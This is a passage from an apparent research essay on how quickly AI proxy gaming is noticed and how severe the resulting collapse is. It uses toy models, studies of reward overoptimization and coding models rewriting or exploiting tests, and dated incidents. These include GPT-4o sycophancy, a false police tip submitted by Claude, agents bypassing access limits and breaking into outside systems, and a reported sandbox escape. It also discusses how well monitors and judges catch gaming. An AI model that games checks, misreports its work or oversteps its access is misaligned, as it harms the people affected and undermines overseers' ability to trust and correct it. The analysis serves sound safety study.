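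Carreras and colleagues found that, in some cases, measures that prevented small blackouts made large ones more frequent. In their model, small blackouts prompt upgrades. If operators prevent them without strengthening the grid, demand keeps growing on the same lines, and a disturbance too large for the operators to contain hits a grid with less spare capacity.

The grid model gives a reason why preventing small failures could be harmful even when nothing games a proxy or looks for loopholes. The harm depends on whether people still fix the underlying weakness. For example, an AI company might filter its model's output to block harmful answers before users see them. If the company studies the blocked answers and improves the model, it loses nothing by preventing the visible failures. If it treats the lack of complaints as success, it is closer to the operators in the simulation. The grid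 model can't show how often real companies do this.

### Bubbles that outlive their discovery

People may not stop a problem even when they discover it. During the internet boom, the manager of the Tiger hedge fund thought technology stocks were overvalued and refused to buy them. The fund closed because its returns could not keep up. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the Quantum Fund, also thought they were overvalued but held on to them, and resigned after heavy losses. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) uses both cases to introduce a model in which well-informed traders let a bubble grow.

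In the model, overconfident investors keep the price rising after it has passed the asset's true value. Professional traders discover that the asset is overpriced one after another, but none knows how many others found out earlier. The bubble bursts once a certain share of the professionals have sold. Each wants to profit from the rising price and still sell before the crash, so each waits until the growing risk of a crash outweighs the gain from holding on longer.

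If selling is what bursts the bubble, its share of the price at the crash is

(g − r) × (1 − e^(−ληκ)) / λ

where g is the growth rate of the price, r is the safe rate of return, η is the time it takes for all the professionals to find out, and κ is the share of them who must sell. The average wait before the price first departs from true value is 1/λ.

Suppose that wait is ten years, the professionals all discover the bubble over two years, and it bursts once half of them sell. If the price grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the safe return, the bubble makes up about 19 percent of the price when it bursts. If the price grows 40 points faster, the share doubles to 38 percent. The crash is larger because faster growth makes it more profitable to wait before selling. Each trader holds on for about ten weeks after discovering the bubble instead of three, assuming that true value grows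 at the safe rate once the bubble begins.

If the news spreads slowly enough, the professionals never burst the bubble, and it reaches its maximum size even though they have all known about it for some time. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of teaching notes on the model, Levin (2006) explains why this knowledge is not enough. If the news takes two years to reach everyone, all the professionals know after two years, but they don't all know that they all know until four years have passed. They never reach common knowledge, which would require everyone to know that everyone knows, and so on without end.

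AI companies could face a similar problem if each knew its systems were gaming a proxy but feared losing customers if it alone stopped. Clarke describes a police chief who realizes a prediction algorithm is biased but can't easily give it up, because reported crime would probably rise and damage the chief's career. Companies that profit from such systems may also lobby against regulation, and for a while it may be unclear whether the systems do more harm than good.

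The analogy has limits. A trader who sells just before the crash keeps the profits, but nobody could avoid the catastrophe in Christiano's story by getting out early. An AI company might also gain customers by being the first to fix its product. And the bubble depends on traders learning at different times that the asset is overpriced. If all the professionals learn this at once, and know that the others have too, each wants to sell just before the rest and no bubble forms. Similarity among AI systems could therefore help if every company learned of a shared flaw from the same public discovery.

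In the model, public news can burst a bubble even if it contains nothing new about the asset, because it lets traders sell at the same time. A public report on a flaw in AI systems might likewise be more likely to set off a collapse than private warnings with the same content. But a joint attempt to sell can fail if too few traders know about the bubble yet. Those who sold then learn that the crash is further off than they feared and buy back in, which leaves the bubble temporarily stronger than before.

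## A simple model of lag and severity

Both views could be right under different conditions, and a small model helps identify those conditions. The model below is new and illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the divergence grows by v units a month once an AI system starts gaming its proxy. The outcome collapses when the divergence reaches the buffer, B, so the collapse lag is B/v months. With a buffer of 12 units, the lag is 12 months if the divergence grows by 1 unit a month, and 1 month if it grows by 12 units a month. Faster optimization or greater scale can raise v.

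### Finding the gaming in time

Suppose reviewers find gaming at a steady rate h of 0.1 per month, which gives them roughly a 10 percent chance in any one month. Their chance of finding it before the collapse is

1 − exp(−hB/v)

This is 70 percent at the slow speed (v = 1) and 10 percent at the fast speed (v = 12). The reviewers are equally good in both cases, but at the fast speed they have a twelfth of the time.

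The hopeful view differs only in assuming that visible mishaps, rather than reviewers, expose the gaming, at a rate of 0.1 per new unit of divergence. The collapse always comes at 12 units, so the chance of discovery before then is 70 percent whether those units build up over a year or a month. The customer-service bot that promises false refunds fits this assumption.

Other kinds of damage cause mishaps only if they last. If an automated system cuts the fire-safety budget of a chain of warehouses, the chance of a fire that reveals the problem depends on how many warehouses lack sprinklers and for how many months. Suppose the monthly risk of a mishap is proportional to the total divergence so far, and gives a 70 percent chance of discovery at the slow speed. At the fast speed the chance is again only 10 percent, because the damage exists for a twelfth as long before the collapse. The hopeful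 view therefore holds only if mishaps follow quickly from each new bit of damage.

Ecologists have found a similar contrast in populations close to collapse. These populations tend to recover more slowly from small disturbances, which produces statistical warning signs. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, simulated populations under steadily increasing harvesting. When the records were equally long, faster increases generally gave stronger warnings, because the population moved further towards collapse in the same time. When each record covered the population's whole history, the result reversed, because populations that collapsed quickly left less data. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, cut the food supply of microscopic predators in the laboratory to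 zero over 20, 15 or 10 days. Speed had a modest effect there. The best warning methods scored about 0.7 for the slowest decline and 0.6 for the fastest, where the score is the share of true alarms minus the share of false ones.

Reviewers can also get faster. If they find gaming at twelve times the old rate, the chance of discovery at the fast speed returns to 70 percent, because that chance depends only on the ratio of h to v. To judge whether real reviewers keep up, we need evidence on how quickly people have noticed gaming so far.

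### The time it takes to respond

After people discover the gaming, they still have to stop it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a possible sequence of detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and intervening. If the steps after detection take R months, the divergence grows by another vR before the gaming stops. If R is half a month, that growth is 0.5 units at the slow speed and 6 units, half of the buffer, at the fast speed. To prevent the collapse, people have to discover the gaming before the divergence reaches B − vR.

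| How people find the gaming | v | Chance of finding it before the collapse | Chance of finding it in time to prevent the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, 0.1 per month | 1 | 70% | 68% |
| Reviewers, 0.1 per month | 12 | 10% | 5% |
| Mishaps, 0.1 per unit of divergence | 1 | 70% | 68% |
| Mishaps, 0.1 per unit of divergence | 12 | 70% | 45% |
| Faster reviewers, 1.2 per month | 12 | 70% | 45% |

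So even frequent mishaps or faster reviewers do not fully make up for speed if the response stays slow. At v = 24, the gaming uses up the buffer in half a month, and people could not prevent the collapse even if they noticed the gaming immediately. To get back to 68 percent at the fast speed, both the reviewing and the response would have to be twelve times faster.

Automation could shorten the response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem, and that some safeguards block dangerous actions without detecting anything. *AIR* (2026) tested an automated incident-response system for AI agents, and its checks took up only a small fraction of the agents' running time. In conventional computer security, detecting and containing a breach often takes days to months. The two are not directly comparable, because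 *AIR* timed the handling of single steps in an agent's task rather than whole incidents.

### How large the collapse is

In the basic model, the collapse comes at 12 units of divergence at any speed, so faster optimization makes it come sooner but doesn't make it smaller. A faster collapse would be smaller only if some other factor that worsens the collapse grew with calendar time.

The number of people who depend on the system may grow during the lag before a collapse. If a service starts with 1,000 users and gains 1,000 a month, a collapse after one month affects 2,000 people and a collapse after twelve months affects 13,000. But if people also adopt the service twelve times faster, it has 13,000 users after one month, and the early collapse affects as many people as the late one.

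When damage takes time to show, a faster collapse can also be a larger one. Let T be the time between doing the damage and seeing it. The collapse lag is T + B/v, and the total loss by the time of the collapse is B + vT. With the lender's $3 million reserve, $500,000 of losses per monthly batch and 30-month wait, the formulas give the same 36 months and $18 million as before. If the lender makes bad loans twelve times as fast, it goes bankrupt after 30.5 months with a loss of $183 million, so the collapse comes about 15 percent sooner and is about ten times as large. If the reserve also grew twelvefold, the lender would last the full 36 months and lose $216 million.

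Gaming can also shrink the buffer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and earns rewards for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens these thresholds and alters the simulator that tests its code. Outages fall, but the grid loses some of its margin against a catastrophic blackout. If a buffer of 12 units shrinks by 1 unit a month while the divergence grows by 1, the divergence reaches the buffer after six months instead of twelve.

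### One hundred systems

Suppose there are 100 AI systems, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in any period. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a period is 63 percent, and the first failure comes after about 1.6 periods on average. The chance that five or more fail in the same period is only 0.3 percent. If the systems are perfectly correlated, the chance of any failure is only 1 percent per period, so the first failure comes after 100 periods on average, but all 100 systems then fail together.

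The average loss is one system per period in both cases. Correlation matters because people can learn from failures that come one at a time, and because working systems can take over from a few broken ones. Adding more systems also does not reduce the risk they all share, a pattern that recurs in simulated markets.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Nuclear engineers have long used models that mix the two kinds of failure. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (Atwood, 1980) describes one in which components can fail individually or in random shocks that hit the whole set. Each component has the same chance of failing in a shock.

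Suppose half of each AI system's 1 percent risk comes from its own faults and half from a shock that takes down all 100. The chance of at least one failure per period is then about 40 percent, so the first failure comes after about 2.5 periods on average, while the shock comes on average only once in 200. People would see many small failures, fix their causes and perhaps conclude that they understood the risks, even though those failures had nothing to do with the shock.

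### Common flaws and common triggers

Engineers use the term common cause failure (CCF) for several components failing together. It requires both a fault and a trigger, which are easy to confuse. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines it as a concurrent failure in which one specific event triggers a systematic fault, or several causally related ones. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consideration for CCF Modeling* describes the same combination in software, where copies must contain the same defect and meet the same conditions that activate it.

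Many spacecraft run the same software on three or four identical computers, so a software failure would normally affect all the computers in the same way at the same time, according to Prokop's *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (2022). In 1996, two identical guidance units on the Ariane 5 rocket shut down almost together for this reason, and the rocket was lost.

Suppose a hundred companies use the same AI model and so share its flaws, but their customers ask different things at different times. Each company has a 1 percent chance per period of meeting a situation that triggers a shared flaw, independently of the others. The first failure comes after about 1.6 periods on average. If people recognize the cause and repair every copy within five periods of that failure, about six companies' copies will have failed and the other 94 will be safe from the flaw.

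If each of the 100 systems had its own flaw instead, the first failure would also come early, but the repair would protect only one system. If they shared both the flaw and the trigger, all 100 would fail together, after 100 periods on average, with no earlier failure to prompt a repair. A shared flaw can therefore be better or much worse than separate flaws, depending on whether the systems encounter its trigger separately or together.

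Separate triggers can become common ones. A vendor might send all its customers a faulty update on the same night, or an attacker might publish a trick that works on every copy. A long run of scattered failures and successful repairs does not rule out a flaw that only a common trigger would expose.

An ecological model gives some independent support for the idea that shared shocks can hide warnings. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* describes a simulation of juveniles, adults and predators in which the predators eventually die out as their death rate rises. When random disturbances hit the three groups independently, the number of juveniles fluctuated more as the collapse approached, which served as a warning. The warning disappeared when the same disturbances hit all three groups, but it also disappeared when disturbances hit only the adults, so correlation was not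 the only thing that hid it.

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, warns that using different software to protect against a common flaw adds complexity and has limited value against errors in the requirements. A proxy is much like a requirement, so if fifty lenders build separate systems that all reward first-year success, many of those systems may still find the loans with low early payments. EPRI notes that designers can also make defects harmless by preventing the conditions that trigger them. For example, the lenders could limit how many loans reach their large third-year payments in the same month, so that a sudden rise in interest rates would hit fewer borrowers at once.

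### Does divergence grow steadily?

The model assumes that divergence grows at a constant rate, but some of its results don't depend on this. If a system goes through the same changes twelve times as fast, the collapse lag falls to a twelfth, whatever path the divergence takes. The path does affect how much damage happens while people respond, and whether they can foresee trouble from past trends.

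Steady divergence does not always end in collapse. In the benign case that Majka and El-Mhamdi identified, the goal keeps improving as selection gets stricter. Suppose the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, and the goal's variance is three times the discrepancy's. Under strong selection, about three quarters of each extra point of score is then real improvement and the rest is error, so the gap grows steadily without anything getting worse. This section's model applies only where a growing gap means growing harm, as it does at the lender.

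For AI systems trained on human preferences, the classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This is the experiment described earlier, in which the "true" score peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. They expressed the amount of optimization as d, the square root of a statistical measure of how far the optimized language model's answers had moved from where they started. For reinforcement learning, the true score was

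R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the model supplying the proxy score. For the simpler method of generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, it was

R = d(α − βd)

Both formulas give that rise and fall. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues' results imply that d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a true score that peaked at step 1,000 would be back at its starting level around step 2,700. Picking the best answer increases d much more slowly. Choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 1,000 takes sixty times the computation but increases d by only about 30 percent.

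The proxy score rose roughly in a straight line with d at high levels of optimization, so under reinforcement learning the gap between the two scores widened a little faster than d did. Steady growth is a reasonable approximation there, but a worse one for best-of-n selection, where the gap contains a term that grows with the square of d.

Suppose instead that the divergence grows with the square of time, again reaching 12 units after twelve months. After six months it is only 3 units. If the process runs twelve times as fast, the lag shrinks to one month, and a half-month response takes up the second half, when three quarters of the damage occurs. Mishaps then have a 26 percent chance of exposing the gaming in time, compared with 45 percent under steady growth.

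Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the true score peaked at almost the same d for both. This counts against the idea that more capable systems always exhaust a proxy sooner. But they compared only two sizes, and they warned that their formulas may break down for systems able to manipulate the proxy deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found, using GPT-4 as the judge, that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate model of human preferences.

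More human feedback improves the proxy, but the returns diminish sharply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how far developers should optimize against a given amount of feedback, and the predicted gains closely fitted their experiments. The square of the useful d should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons between answers. If every comparison is relevant to the task, increasing the number from 300,000 to 3 million raises the useful d by about 9 percent. A developer who optimizes twelve times as fast can't realistically keep up by collecting more feedback of the same kind.

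#### Sudden shifts

These smooth curves may make us too confident in trends. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained AI systems on nine flawed proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. With five of the proxies, stronger optimization lowered the true reward. In four of those cases, the drop came suddenly once the AI model passed a certain size.

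One proxy rewarded a high average speed on a highway, although the real aim was short journeys. Smaller models let their cars merge from the ramp, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic moved faster but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Nobody could have predicted this from the trend among the smaller models, which merged more and more smoothly.

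In such a case v is close to zero until the system crosses a threshold, and then the whole buffer may disappear at once. Reviewers who check earlier have nothing to find. But Pan and colleagues saw these shifts when they compared models of different sizes, not while watching one model over time, so it is especially important to test for gaming when replacing a model with a more capable one. The proxy may not reveal the problem either. When Pan and colleagues gave cars finer control over their acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

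*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation for abrupt changes. Suppose a traveller wants to go 60 degrees east of north but has a device that measures only progress north. In an open field, each metre they walk north takes them half a metre in the direction they want. Then they reach a fence that runs north-west. Following it still takes them north, so the device keeps registering progress, but each metre along the fence takes them about a quarter of a metre the wrong way.

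In reinforcement learning, the field is the set of behaviors the system could adopt, and the fences are the limits of what is possible. The divergence grows steadily along each straight stretch, and its rate can jump at a fence. The divergence does not always do harm. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 small experiments that Karwowski and colleagues ran.

They also found a possible warning sign that does not require measuring the goal. Progress on the proxy slows at each fence, just as the walker gets less far north per metre walked. Someone who knows roughly how far the proxy could differ from the goal can calculate when to stop. In the experiments this rule always prevented the fall, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

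#### Recent training runs

Experiments on language models in 2026 showed both gradual and abrupt changes. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model against an incomplete set of tests that it could exploit in three ways. The model's pass rate on these tests rose to 86 percent, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent around step 100 and then collapsed to 12 percent. Outright cheating, the most recognizable form of gaming, became frequent only around step 164, after real performance had started to fall.

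Beigi and colleagues showed the model solutions that cheated and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model's understanding of the cheating passed their chosen threshold about 40 training steps before cheating became frequent, which could have served as an early warning. If those steps ran twelve times faster, people would have a twelfth of the time to act on it.

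After the model had started cheating, Beigi and colleagues rewarded it for passing the complete tests instead, and the share of solutions that involved cheating fell from 40 percent to 3 percent. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, cheating became frequent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In a system with this history, the lag after a relapse may be much shorter than B/v suggests, because the system does not have to learn gaming from scratch.

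Gaming can also decline before it grows. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two language models first tried to rewrite the tests that judged their code, and failed. From about step 10 they solved the problems honestly, but from about step 25 they returned to cheating, this time successfully. A reviewer who looked only at step 20 would have seen the improvement but not the later cheating. The pattern held in five runs of each model.

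Some systems never start gaming the proxy. Only two of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning, and the other six got better at the real task. The two that cheated got worse at the real task as the cheating emerged. Such a decline can be substantial without being sudden. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose accuracy on unseen questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent between steps 500 and 1,000 while its reward rose.

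Growth is therefore roughly steady during some stretches of training, but this does little to predict when the next change will come. The main results about timing and size depend more on the following conditions.

| Collapse | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner and smaller | Harm shows quickly, and people adopt the system no faster than before | The collapse comes after 1 month instead of 12 and affects 2,000 users instead of 13,000 |
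| Sooner and smaller | Systems with a common flaw meet its trigger separately, and one repair reaches them all | The first failure comes after 1.6 periods instead of 100, and about 6 systems fail instead of 100 |
| Sooner and larger | Harm takes a fixed time to show, and the system does more of it each month | The lender fails after 30.5 months instead of 36 and loses $183 million instead of $18 million |
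| Sooner and larger | Adoption speeds up more than the divergence does | The divergence grows 12 times as fast and the service gains users 20 times as fast, so a collapse after 1 month affects 21,000 people instead of 13,000 |
| Later and larger | Systems share both a flaw and its trigger | All 100 systems fail together after 100 periods, whereas independent systems start failing one or two at a time after 1.6 |
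| Later and larger | Repairs leave an equal amount of damage that takes longer to show | The lender's bad loans fail after 30 months instead of 3, so it goes bankrupt after 36 months instead of 9 and loses $18 million instead of $4.5 million |

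## How quickly gaming by AI systems has been noticed

Only a few cases of gaming by AI systems can be dated reliably, and the time before anyone noticed ranges from days to years. The start of the gaming is usually uncertain, because a flaw may exist long before any system exploits it. The date of discovery can also be ambiguous, because people inside a company often have doubts well before the public hears about the problem.

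### Four dated cases

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

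The proxy was user approval. The update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). The lender made a similar mistake when it rewarded first-year success.

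The checks before launch had the same weakness. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but these didn't measure flattery. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it liked it. The lag from release to detection was about three days, but the gaming began during training, and the expert testers had partly noticed it before launch.

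Three days can still expose many people to a faulty model. Users reported that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat (2025), and ChatGPT had 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. If 100 million of them used the new version on each of four days, a service with one million daily users would need more than a year to match that exposure. People caught the sudden increase in sycophancy within days, but OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

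Something similar happened that month on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. Meta announced its Llama 4 models on April 5 and advertised that one of them ranked second. Within about three days, outsiders pointed out that the ranked version was not the one Meta had released for download, which later ranked 32nd.

Outsiders took longer to document what Meta had done before the launch. At the end of April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site between January and March. Picking the best of many versions inflates a score even when all of them are equally good. If luck moves each version's rating by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis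 and said that private testing was open to every developer.

It took about 13 months for someone to report a flaw in SWE-bench Verified, the set of software tasks that Wang and colleagues later attacked. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and in September 2025 a researcher at Meta reported that agents could look up a task's fix in the project's version history, and that some had done so. Nobody knows when a model first used the flaw. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set. It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59 percent of them. The harm was mostly that people had compared models using misleading scores.

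The longest lag was at Facebook, which in January 2018 began ranking posts by a score for "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, a plain reshare or an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook intended the change to bring friends and family closer together, but angry arguments also produce many comments, and publishers and political parties learned to provoke them. The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about this in the autumn of 2018, and the company's own researchers documented the problem. The public learned of their findings only in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen.

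| Case | Proxy | Earliest known start | Discovery | Found by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | User approval | Release, April 24–25, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | Users and OpenAI staff | About 3 days |
| Private tests on Chatbot Arena | Users' votes | January 2025 | April 2025 | Outside researchers | Up to 4 months |
| Version history in SWE-bench Verified | Passing tests | August 2024 | September 2025 | A researcher at another company | Up to 13 months |
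| Facebook ranking | Points for interactions | January 2018 | 2018 inside the company, September 2021 in public | Publishers and staff, then a whistleblower | Under 1 year, then 44 months |

### Unintended actions at Anthropic

Anthropic's recent disclosures give more exact dates. They are evidence of how quickly people detect unwanted behavior, but the behavior they describe is not clearly proxy gaming.

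On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form as a witness who recalled seeing someone matching the description nearby. The notification email went to spam, and nobody at the police department read it.

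Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It stopped the test that day but did not tell the police until October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the tip until then and called the delay unacceptable.

It is unclear whether the false tip raised any score, and Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three kinds of behavior besides submitting sensitive forms: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to evade the limits of a web tool. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to "persistence",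 meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. Persistence looks more like gaming than the false tip does, since a finished task may be a proxy for what the user wanted, but Anthropic does not say that a flawed reward caused it.

The behavior also recurred before anyone noticed it. According to press reports summarized by Novaknown, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. Nobody processed them, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal. Catching the first application within a few weeks might have prevented the other 19.

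More serious incidents took even longer to find. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs, and it found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The search left out some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering records for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and then found a fourth case, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

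Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work.

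In each of these cases, Anthropic had the evidence in its own records from the first day, and nearly all of the lag came before anyone searched them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier the company has since built. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action and alerts a person. This could cut the lag for such behavior to almost nothing. But the model that sent the false tip was meant to have internet access, so the classifier might not have stopped it. Anthropic also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

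### When models start to cheat

Experiments can date the start of gaming much more precisely than real cases can. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text-based games so that software could record exactly when a model used one. In one experiment, models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They also had access to files, one of which contained the answer.

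Three models each played 20 of these series. They often played several games before first reading the answer file, and after that they almost always read it again. Two other models never read it in this setup.

Roth and colleagues' wider comparison of 12 models used series of only three games, so it may understate cheating by models that are slow to start.

Cheating is easier to catch when a model does it often. Suppose a reviewer checks one game in ten at random. If the model cheats in every game, the reviewer will catch it after about ten games on average. If the model cheats in one game in a hundred, that will take about a thousand games.

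A model's use of one exploit is also a poor guide to its use of another. In the wider comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast read hidden answers in 56 percent of its series and GPT-5.4 in none. Yet the two models exploited a bug in the game's code about equally often, in 32 and 28 percent of series. A company that tested only whether models read hidden answers would have thought GPT-5.4 was safe. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it.

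### How well automated checkers recognize gaming

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and tests that the agents could read and edit. It used hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and language models as judges to look for gaming.

The judges detected gaming most reliably. On problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 missed none of the known cases and raised one false alarm, whereas the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. The hidden tests were less reliable. In three cases, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote a shortcut that passed both the visible and hidden tests without solving the general problem.

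This suggests that better models are better at detecting gaming, but the evidence is limited. The dataset contained only 12 confirmed examples. People reviewed the solutions that an automated method had flagged and only spot-checked the rest. Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many cheats got past every check, but their design could not rule it out.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested six models as judges on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. The best judge gave a gaming example a higher suspicion score than an honest one about 96 percent of the time. But the four strongest judges with full results did worse on records of agents using tools over many steps, which are the examples that matter most for companies that use AI agents. Their accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower than on the other examples, and the share of gaming they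 caught was 25 to 28 points lower.

The two groups of examples differed in several ways, so the number of steps may not explain the whole drop. But Quan and colleagues left out any record longer than 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), and agents that work for hours can produce much longer records.

False alarms also slow discovery. The best judge wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of honest examples. Suppose a company runs a million tasks, one in a thousand involves gaming, and the judge catches 90 percent of those. It will flag 900 cases of gaming and about 35,000 honest tasks, so about one alarm in 40 will be real. Investigators may take weeks to reach a real case that the judge flagged within seconds.

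More advanced exploits are not always harder for judges to recognize. This matters because *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* predicts that stronger optimization will push models from flattery and padding towards tampering with tests and tools. The stronger judges in *RH-Detect* were right on at least 98 percent of examples in which a model might have rewritten the code that scored it. They did worst, at 54 to 72 percent, on examples in which a model might have interfered with the test environment, such as by changing a time limit, but there were only 43 of these.

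It is also unclear whether gaming is becoming more common. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend by release date across all the models they tested. Anthropic's newer reasoning models gamed less than its older ones, but the researchers could not rule out that the gaming had shifted to harder tasks. This is plausible because most models in the game experiments cheated more as the games got harder. None of these studies measured how long people take to discover gaming in real use, so they don't show whether that time is getting longer or shorter as models improve.

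### Fraud by people

Human fraud provides a rough benchmark. The 2024 *Report to the Nations*, based on a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 1,921 cases of people defrauding the organizations they worked for. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Tips exposed 43 percent of the cases, more than three times as many as any other method.

By that standard, detection doesn't look unusually slow in the AI cases. Most were noticed within about a year, at least inside the company. But fraudsters usually try to hide what they do, whereas Anthropic could read Claude's actions in its logs, so one might have expected it to notice much sooner. The same lag also does more damage if the AI system causes harm faster than a dishonest employee would.

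### What separates short lags from long ones

How quickly gaming is noticed seems to depend most on whether users can see it. ChatGPT's users saw the flattery in their own conversations, could compare it with the previous week's answers, and could post examples. Facebook had more than two billion users in 2018, several times as many as ChatGPT had in 2025, but none of them could see what their feed would have looked like under a different ranking. A large number of users therefore doesn't guarantee early discovery. The false-tip case had no user, and the only person likely to notice was a police officer who never saw the email.

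Access to data helps reveal problems that ordinary users can't see. Anyone could download Llama 4 and compare it with the version in the ranking. SWE-bench Verified was public, so a researcher at another company could find its flaw. Outsiders had no such access to Facebook's data and had to wait for a leak. Access can help even before an outsider has read anything. Anthropic, for example, discovered its fourth incident while preparing records for METR.

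People's interests probably affect how they respond to gaming more than how soon they discover it. Facebook's staff recognized the problem fairly early, but the ranking kept people engaged, and Mark Zuckerberg resisted some of the proposed fixes because he feared losing that engagement. The company did not reduce the value of an angry reaction to zero until September 2020. OpenAI began to correct GPT-4o on the day it recognized the problem, when users were already complaining in public and it had an older version ready. Rivals can have an interest in reporting gaming. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had several authors who worked at Cohere, which makes competing models.

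Speed explains less, though it may have helped with GPT-4o, because an abrupt change is easy to notice. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering each month for two years, users might have got used to it. This fits the hopeful view, at least for behavior that users can see. At Anthropic, automated testing produced records much faster than people could read them, so speed may have delayed discovery. Speed had no obvious effect in the Facebook case. These cases also differ in visibility, data access and incentives, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of speed. It would be better to compare fast and slow releases of similar changes by the same company.

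### Gaming that nobody has found

These cases include only gaming that someone noticed, so they probably leave out the longest lags. The fraud figures have the same problem.

This can falsely suggest that people are discovering gaming faster. Suppose gaming starts when a system is released, and the time to discovery is equally likely to be anything from zero to four years, for old and new systems alike. People have by now found every case in systems released four years ago, after an average of two years. They have found only a quarter of the cases in systems released one year ago, after an average of six months. Someone who compared only the discovered cases would wrongly conclude that detection had become four times as fast. Most AI agents are less than ten years old, so no case involving them could yet have taken ten years to discover.

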